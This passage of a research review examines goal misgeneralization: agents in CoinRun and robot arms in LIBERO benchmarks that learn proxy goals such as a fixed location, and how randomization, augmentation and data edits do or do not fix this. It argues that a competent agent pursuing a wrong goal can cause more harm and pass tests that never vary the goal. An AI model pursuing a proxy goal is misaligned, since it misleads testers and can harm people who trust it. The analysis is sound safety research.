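Structural randomization has a more predictable drawback, since it gives the agent more to learn. Ko and Ok's experiments show this most clearly for visual variety. After the same number of steps, agents trained on many backgrounds from the start scored 85% as high on those backgrounds as PPO did on the single background it trained on. In Heist, learning the task on one background and adding variety afterwards worked better. An agent trained this way, with distillation as the second step, reached 8.15 on all 15 backgrounds, while one trained directly on the 15 reached 6.53.

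Distillation can't teach a policy to handle changes in the coin's position. It works for changes in background because the right action stays the same, so the old policy can serve as the teacher. When the coin moves, the right action changes, and the policy can learn it only through further training with reward.

How much varied layouts reduce training performance depends on the network. In the CoinRun experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, greater variety lowered the small network's success on its training levels by almost 9 percentage points, but the deeper network's by little more than 1. Agents with less training time or capacity would presumably lose more. Very wide variation can also require a great deal of training. The robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube trained for 13,000 simulated years.

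Structural randomization also requires the ability to change the task, and Ko and Ok note that accurate simulators of practical systems are hard to obtain.

Random generators also produce levels that nobody can solve. In the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this applied to about 18% of ordinary levels. The waste is larger than that figure implies, because an unsolvable maze always runs to its limit of 128 steps. If a solved maze takes 20 steps on average, the unsolvable ones use up

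0.18 × 128 / (0.18 × 128 + 0.82 × 20) ≈ 58%

of the agent's experience. A solver that discards impossible mazes fixes this cheaply where one exists. For a robot's workbench or a realistic driving scene, it may be hard to know whether a level has a solution.

Randomization can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose an agent has to cross a gap and can't tell whether the floor is icy. Jumping earns 10 on a dry floor and −20 on ice, while walking round earns 4 on either. If 5% of floors are icy, jumping is better because it earns 8.5 on average. But if a designer makes 30% of training floors icy to be safe, jumping earns only 1 on average in training, so the agent learns to walk round every time. When it is then used where 5% of floors are icy, it earns 4 instead of an average of 8.5.

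Training to minimize the worst regret doesn't solve this, because it ignores how rare ice is. With these numbers, the policy with the smallest maximum regret jumps only one time in five, even if just one floor in a million is icy. The numbers are invented, but any agent has to compromise between levels it can't tell apart. The results from Peng and colleagues' robot arm are consistent with this. The arm succeeded more often when it had a memory of its earlier movements, although we can't tell from success rates alone whether the arm without memory was being cautious.

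Curricula can reduce both the extra training that randomization requires and the excessive caution it can produce. Automatic domain randomization widens each parameter's range only when the agent copes with the current one, and Ko and Ok cite a method that makes randomized levels gradually harder. But a curriculum that leaves the coin at the far right until the agent plays well teaches the proxy goal first, and Brown and Young found that early preferences tend to persist. It seems better to start with few obstacles and gentle physics but vary the coin's position from the beginning.

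A designer can measure most of these drawbacks as longer training or lower returns. Varying where rewarded things are is therefore the safer default when the proxy is unknown and such variation is possible. The main danger is that the designer varies many things but misses the one relation that matters.

### A more competent agent with the wrong goal

Both approaches can make an agent robust but leave its goal wrong. This can arguably make outcomes worse, because an agent with the wrong goal does more harm the better it functions, though some people would count the robustness as partial progress.

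Whether it does depends on the stakes. Let c be the share of new levels in which the agent stays competent, and β the share in which its proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Competent behaviour is worth u when the two agree and −b when they don't, and fumbling is worth −a. The expected outcome is

c · [(1 − β) · u − β · b] − (1 − c) · a.

Raising c makes this worse only if

β · b > (1 − β) · u + a.

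With u = 10 and a = 1, competence does harm once b exceeds 12 if β = 0.5, or 100 if β = 0.1. The argument is therefore strongest when pursuing the proxy is occasionally disastrous, and weak when it only wastes time.

In CoinRun, the standard example, greater competence can't lower the score, because an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, and so does one that falls into a chasm. Competence may even raise the score, since an agent that survives will pick up some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' claim that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is more dangerous than incompetence is plausible, but CoinRun can't demonstrate it.

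The best evidence that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one comes from Shah and colleagues, whose agent learned to follow an expert through coloured spheres. When a different partner led it to the wrong spheres, it did far worse than an agent moving at random. An agent unable to follow its partner would have lost fewer points. But Shah and colleagues didn't vary how robust the agent was, so their result doesn't show that augmentation makes matters worse. No one seems to have tested that directly by taking agents with the same wrong goal, making some of them robust to new images, and measuring the harm both groups do in levels where the goal is wrong and the images are unfamiliar.

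The argument also applies to variation that isn't visual. Training on two million CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right makes an agent just as competent at running right as any image filter could. Random friction does the same for a robot with a fixed target. To remedy a wrong goal, the variation must include the relation between the goal and its proxy.

There are two good replies. First, clumsiness is an unreliable safeguard, because a clumsy robot can also hurt someone and nobody controls when it will fail. Second, competence makes a wrong goal easier to detect. If an agent falls into the first chasm, testers learn nothing about its goal, but if it clears every obstacle and then ignores the coin, they can see that it was not pursuing the coin. They can see this only if someone moves the coin before deployment. If the coin stays in place during testing, the robust agent looks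 ready to use, and people may trust it in settings where they would not have used a clumsier one.

Late distillation makes it practical to train an agent on plain images, move the rewarded objects to check what it pursues, correct the training levels if necessary, and only then make it robust to new backgrounds. In Ko and Ok's experiments, that last step used half a million frames after 20 million steps of ordinary training, so leaving it until after the check would add little training.

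## Evidence from robot manipulation

A robot that handles objects can face the same ambiguity as the CoinRun agent. If a can stands in the same place in every training episode, reaching for the can and reaching for that place are the same movement. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

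Most of the evidence on vision-language-action models comes from imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded demonstrations and receives no reward. The open model OpenVLA, for example, learned the LIBERO benchmark tasks only by copying successful demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). "Proxy goal" is a looser term when there is no reward, but the argument about optima still applies because a policy that always moves to the usual place still matches the demonstrations when the frames are recoloured.

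### New surfaces, lights and cameras

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each feature of a scene affects an imitation-learned policy. The robot had trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations and had to pick up a named object, such as a Pepsi can, from a cabinet top.

| What changed | Success |
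|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Distractor objects | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 52.8% |
| Camera direction | 45.8% |

Judging by the percentages, each factor had only a few dozen trials, so the order of the three mild changes is uncertain. This policy had trained with random crops and random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. Crops helped most with new camera directions and, to the researchers' surprise, with new table textures. Colour changes also helped with textures. Even with both augmentations, the robot failed about half the time on a new table surface. These are probably capability failures caused by appearance, but the study reports only success rates, not where the arm went.

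The study by Xie and colleagues also can't show whether the robot pursued locations rather than objects, because they shuffled the objects between trials and never tested object position as a separate factor. The closest structural factor they tested was the table's position, which they varied in simulation. Shifts of up to 2.5 cm were about as hard for the robot to handle as new table textures. Training on 100 simulated environments instead of 5 reduced the largest drop in success rate from about 40 percentage points to under 10. Those environments varied in both appearance and table position, so the improvement isn't evidence for one remedy over the other.

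### When the object is somewhere else

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) changed the objects' looks, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. In one test, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The arm made the same grasping motion when alphabet soup replaced the bottle, when nothing stood there, and when the instruction was random letters. Models that solved over 90% of standard tasks often solved none when the objects' positions changed, though π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, still succeeded in 38% of trials in one group of tasks.

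*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, solved 97.1% of the standard tasks. Its success rate fell most when the arm started in a different pose (37.2%) or the camera viewpoint changed (59.7%), and less with new object layouts (77.1%), lighting (85.8%) or backgrounds (92.4%). Among the layout changes, several models performed well with extra objects but much worse with a displaced target. Fei and colleagues attribute this to "positional bias", a reliance on memorized positions.

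Layout scores on LIBERO-Plus are much higher than position scores on LIBERO-PRO, probably because the changes are milder. LIBERO-Plus also includes levels that only add distractors, while LIBERO-PRO's position test makes the target and another object swap places. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran six imitation-learned models on the swap test and recorded where the gripper first closed. These are the results for the tasks of putting a grocery item in a basket:

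| Model | Success on standard LIBERO | First grasp on moved target | Success after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 22.0% | 16.6% |

The first row concerns OpenVLA-OFT, which *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trained for LIBERO with random crops and colour jitter. This is the closest robotic counterpart to the missing CoinRun experiment, because the target stayed in place during training while the images varied. When the target was then moved, the model's first grasp landed on it in about 1 of 500 episodes. There is no version without augmentation for comparison, but augmentation can't have helped much if the rate was still only 0.2%.

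It is less clear how the π models in the table were trained. *One View, One Action* (2026) fine-tuned its own copy of π0.5 with colour jitter, crops and small rotations, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) also used image augmentation for π0.5. Image augmentation is evidently common, but these were different copies from the ones in the table.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, with 94.1% on new backgrounds, for a model that also predicts how scenes will change. It says its method alone doesn't solve the problems posed by new viewpoints or large rearrangements of objects.

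### What the arm goes for

A failed grasp at the target's old location has at least two possible causes. The familiar scene may prompt the robot to repeat a familiar movement whatever the instruction, or the object's name may prompt it to reach for where that object used to be. To distinguish between these causes, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked the robot for a different object in it.

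When the instructions were changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place that the scene's original task required. This is closer to a visual shortcut, because the movement depended on how the scene looked and barely on the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found the same kind of failure in its own tests, which also changed the instructions. But the cue is the whole arrangement of objects, which is still recognizable after crops and colour jitter.

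The three π models usually went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training. This fits the description of a proxy goal, since the arm moved competently to a learned location that had always matched the object's position.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the π0.5 network could still find the object. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much one part of the input influences another. When a wine bottle moved, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention didn't shift to the bottle's new position.

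They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the arm. One runs through the image, where the object's name picks out matching parts of the picture, and the other runs directly from the words to the movement. π0.5 normally reached a moved target in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked in the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. The network had therefore learned to locate the object, but it often sent the arm to a remembered place instead.

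This led to a correction that needs no new training. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. If v is the adjustment the network proposes, Zhang and colleagues replace it with

ṽ = v + 5·v_g − v_d,

where v_g is the part of v that disappears when the route through the image is blocked and v_d the part that disappears without the direct route. On the grocery tasks, first grasps on the moved target rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on standard LIBERO fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. They chose the factor of 5 using some of the starting positions that also appear in the evaluation, so the gain may be a little flattering, but its size makes lost skill an unlikely explanation for most of these failures.

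In another test, where the target's old place was empty, success also depended on how far the target had moved. π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. π0 reached 42.5%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the arm first heads for a familiar place and then uses nearby visual feedback to adjust its grasp, much as a Maze agent could handle cheese near the corner. Small random shifts in a robot's training scenes may therefore teach it to correct its grasp without teaching it to pursue the object.

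Some failures happen after the first grasp. On LIBERO-PRO's spatial tasks, where the instruction identifies a bowl by its surroundings, π0.5 grasped the right object first in 90.0% of episodes but completed only 45.2%. The scores don't show whether it fumbled the bowl or carried it to a remembered destination.

### Edits that change the look and edits that change the task

Whether an edit to recorded demonstrations can correct a wrong goal depends on what happens to the target and the arm's path.

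| Edit | Does the task change? | Does the right movement change? |
|---|---|---|
| New background or table surface | No | No |
| Same scene from a new viewpoint | No | No |
| Extra object inserted as a distractor | The scene changes, but not the goal | Usually not |
| Target replaced by another object | Yes, a different object is now the target | Not if the new object allows the same grasp |
| Target moved | Yes | Yes |

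*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* tested two of these edits, again with imitation learning. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, filmed from the left, and 20 of moving a snack bag, filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table each time. When the researchers swapped the viewpoints, the robot often moved the bag that had been paired with that viewpoint in training. Human raters scored each trial from 0 for no shortcut to 1 for a clear one.

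| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| Generated images from the other viewpoint added | 0.15 | 55% |
| Recordings of a third object from both viewpoints added | 0 | 75% |

An image model generated the new viewpoints, so the method augmented only the observations. It worked because the misleading cue was visual. Recording the third object worked slightly better, but each condition had only ten trials.

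The paper also explains why variety doesn't always break a correlation. Suppose two sets of recordings share no objects and no viewpoints, and that objects and viewpoints vary independently within each set. A measure of how strongly the viewpoint predicts the object, from 0 to 1, is then

Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of objects and viewpoints in both sets, measured in bits. With one object and one viewpoint per set, C = 0 and Ī = 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints per set, each contributes 2 bits, so C = 8 and Ī = 1/3. The link weakens but remains, because the viewpoint still reveals which set a recording belongs to. Recording some objects from both sets of viewpoints attacks the link directly.

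Variety can even create a link between viewpoint and task. When the number of simulated viewpoints rose from 2 to 10 but each task had its own viewpoint, a small VLA's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. Randomizing a factor helps only if it varies independently of whatever it could be a proxy for, in this case the task.

Their second edit replaced the target object. Software cut the object out of each frame, filled in the background, pasted another object in the same spot and put the original elsewhere as a distractor. This reduced shortcut learning in simulation and on a real arm. The edit can turn a recording of the arm reaching for a banana into one of it reaching for a watermelon, which changes the task but not the arm's path. If the arm reached for the same spot in every recording of a scene, it would do so in the edited recordings too, and the rule "go to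 that spot" would still fit them all.

Moving the target requires a new path for the arm. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, generated such paths in LIBERO's simulator from the original demonstrations. They preserved the gripper's position and angle relative to the object:

new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose.

If the object moves without rotating, the gripper's path shifts by the same distance. For example, if the object was at 10 cm with the gripper at 12 cm, and the object moves to 40 cm, the gripper goes to 42 cm. The simulator replayed each new path, and the researchers kept only the successful ones. They moved and rotated objects and furniture, set tasks in other rooms and on other tables, and paraphrased the instructions. This produced 132,610 training demonstrations. They did not randomize the objects' colours or textures.

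RageVLA succeeded in 94% of LIBERO-PRO's position tests on the grocery tasks, and in 53% and 51% on two other groups of tasks. No earlier model on the benchmark's leaderboard exceeded 20% in any of the three groups. In a separate test where the target moved by 28 cm, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of episodes. Its weakest result came from long tasks with altered object appearance, which the training data had not varied. This would be expected if varying a factor in training mainly prevents failures caused by changes in that factor.

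RageVLA's results can't be attributed to varied data alone, because Singh and Kanjilal also redesigned the network. A separate vision component, trained on positions from the simulator, gives the policy an explicit list of objects and their locations. When the researchers shuffled those locations but left the camera images correct, success on the grocery tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy therefore relied on the positions it received, but nobody has shown how a standard VLA would perform if trained on the same data. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on a different set of more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new viewpoints, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with new layouts, so adding variety to a standard VLA's training data doesn't guarantee a gain as large as RageVLA's.

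### Robots trained with reward

Fewer studies involve reinforcement learning. Fei and colleagues tested one model trained with it, RIPT-VLA, which succeeded in 97.5% of standard tasks and 76.5% of those with new layouts. OpenVLA-OFT scored almost the same. This is unsurprising if RIPT-VLA earned its rewards only in the standard scenes, where going to the usual place earned full reward.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with imitation on a simulated task of placing an object in a container. The training scenes varied in tables, objects and positions, and an image generator supplied some of the table surfaces. PPO did much better on a group of tests that included new positions and objects that moved mid-episode. It performed about as well as imitation on new surfaces and textures. Reward seems to have helped most where the robot had to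 adjust its movements, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying positions, because they varied in training.

The most direct test of image augmentation with reward comes from Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*. They trained π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.5, with PPO on ten LIBERO tasks, starting from versions that had already learned by imitation. Giving augmented images to the actor destroyed both policies. They suspect that PPO then discards too many updates, which resembles the problem with probability ratios that Raileanu and colleagues described. Giving them only to the critic worked. The table shows success on LIBERO-Plus:

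| Model | Critic's images | New cameras | Image noise | New layouts | Mean of five visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Unaltered | 45.7% | 40.7% | 92.2% | 73.9% |
| π0.5 | Blended with photographs | 55.1% | 67.8% | 93.0% | 81.7% |
| π0.5 | Shifted | 57.7% | 54.4% | 92.2% | 78.9% |
| GR00T | Unaltered | 39.4% | 50.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| GR00T | Blended with photographs | 34.0% | 59.3% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
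| GR00T | Shifted | 58.8% | 58.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |

Image augmentation helped π0.5 mainly with camera changes and noise. It did almost nothing for new layouts, where there was little room to improve. Augmenting with shifted images raised GR00T's success by 14.8 points on new layouts but only 1 point on the training tasks, so better general skill doesn't explain the gain. This result fits less well with the view that image augmentation can't help when objects move.

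The result doesn't show that shifts corrected a wrong goal. The layout test includes scenes that only add distractors, and Grooten and Vanschoren report success rates, not where the arm first reached. They also trained each version only once. Shifting the image could instead have improved the critic's estimates when objects appeared in unfamiliar parts of the frame. Recording the first grasp, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show whether GR00T had stopped going to remembered places or had only become better at grasping near them.
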